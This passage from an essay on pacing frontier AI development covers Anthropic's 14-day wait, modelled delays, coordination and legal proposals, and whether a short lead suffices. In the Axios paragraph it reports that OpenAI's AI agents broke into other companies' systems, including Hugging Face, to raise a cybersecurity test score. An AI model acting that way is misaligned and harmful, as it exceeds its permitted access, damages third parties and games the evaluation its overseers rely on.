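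Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This second measure may matter more than the first. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

| Measure | Effect in the AI Futures Project's model |
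|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The result agrees with Lifland's but isn't independent support, since any error in the project's model affects both.

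If only the leader adopted a 60-day wait, the 126 days of delay would use up a four-month lead, and a 14-day wait would use 30% of it (calculated here). That is a good reason for Amodei to adopt the 14-day wait and ask for a law on the 60-day one.

Other critics think Anthropic has offered far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. He generously assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI is improving itself, which would bring the total wait to 84 days. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic may just have finished pretraining one set of models and been ready to spend its computing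 power on their later training anyway. Outsiders can't check this, but another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay.

The best defence of Anthropic in that discussion came from a reader named Roger Dearnaley. He assumed that things go well 80% of the time if a careful company builds powerful AI first, and 60% of the time if anyone else does. On those numbers, a careful company that stops altogether leaves the job to someone less likely to succeed. Slowing a little can still be worthwhile, but a delay that cuts the careful company's chance of being first from 50% to 40% must raise its own chance of success from 80% to 85% to break even (calculated here). The argument depends on the 80% and 60% estimates, and every company in the race can make it about itself.

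### Plans that need no lasting leader

If several developers slow down together, it doesn't matter which of them is ahead. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) described a situation in which each company does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer to slow down. The article followed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had by then signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

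In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause development (Quartz, 2026). A Fudan University commentary on a similar proposal explains that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind technically and commercially without making anyone safer. The pause therefore has to cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped.

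An agreement also has to include everyone who could catch up while it lasts. In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly six months ahead of everyone else, so they could have agreed between themselves to pause for three months without much risk of being caught, but not for a year. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

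Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought companies still weren't using the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

A law can bind all the developers in a country without their consent. The framework that Anthropic proposed earlier in 2026 would make large developers publish a safety plan, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, assigned through a system that would keep them from picking the most lenient one. These requirements are mostly about disclosure and wouldn't slow developers down much. Amodei's November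 proposals go further, with a speed limit and a government power to block dangerous models.

Deciding what to limit is the hard part. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) analyzes a rule under which a company could use a new version of a model only for safety tests until a fixed number of days after filing a fingerprint of it with an auditor. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The rule deliberately lets the company keep training the model during the wait, because otherwise developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate and produce a sudden jump afterwards. Someone would also have to decide when a model is new enough to count, and developers would have a stake in that decision.

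In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting computing power, which an auditor can measure more easily than capability. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research on more capable models. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would postpone the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and propose using the time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

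A national law removes the need for one company to stay ahead, but it reduces the country's lead. A one-year delay is longer than the time any Chinese developer has needed to pass an American leader since mid-2024. The delay could shorten the lead by less than a year, because followers learn a great deal from the leader and would slow down too. But in Gan's model, which allows for this, the follower still needs only about twelve months to catch a leader that stops. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although in *AI 2040* the international deal comes first.

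That deal is Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin, because without one American officials would keep hearing that China will carry on if they slow down alone. The plan doesn't require anyone to stay ahead, but it does require two rival governments to agree and to verify each other's compliance. They may have very little time to do so, since the AI Futures Project now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. If the talks fail, Lifland's fallback is to go as slowly as possible without losing to China, which would require the United States to know how far ahead it is.

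Shared safety methods need the least agreement of all. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that responsible companies that have fallen behind should do safety research that a less responsible leader can import. It also recommends working now on methods that take few resources, because a careless leader won't adopt demanding ones. Such methods remain useful after any change of leader, but the leader has to want them. Rivals copied reasoning models within months because customers would pay for them, but few customers pay extra for a safety test they never see.

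### A short lead at the right moment

People who favour a careful leader can reply that it needs to be ahead only during the few months when AI becomes able to do its own research. A company that happens to be ahead then could use even a short lead well, because its AI systems would be doing much of the safety work and each month would achieve more than a month does now. Amodei made a related argument in September, that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the models of the time.

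Lifland disagrees about how much time is necessary. He expects it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and he doesn't believe that AI companies' plans to automate safety research would shorten this to a year or two. If he is right, no lead recorded since 2023 would have been long enough. This disagreement is harder to settle than the one about the size of leads, because nobody has a good way to measure how much an extra month improves safety.

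Even if six weeks were enough, the right company would have to be ahead at the right time. With three equal developers and frequent changes of leader, a particular careful company has about a one-in-three chance of being first on a date a year away. If its two rivals are each up to eight months behind, as in the earlier example, it has a 68% chance of keeping first place through a six-week delay. The chance of both is about 23%. If two of the three companies are careful and agree to slow down together, only the third could overtake them, and the chance that one of them is first and the third doesn't pass them during the delay is about 55% (both figures calculated here).
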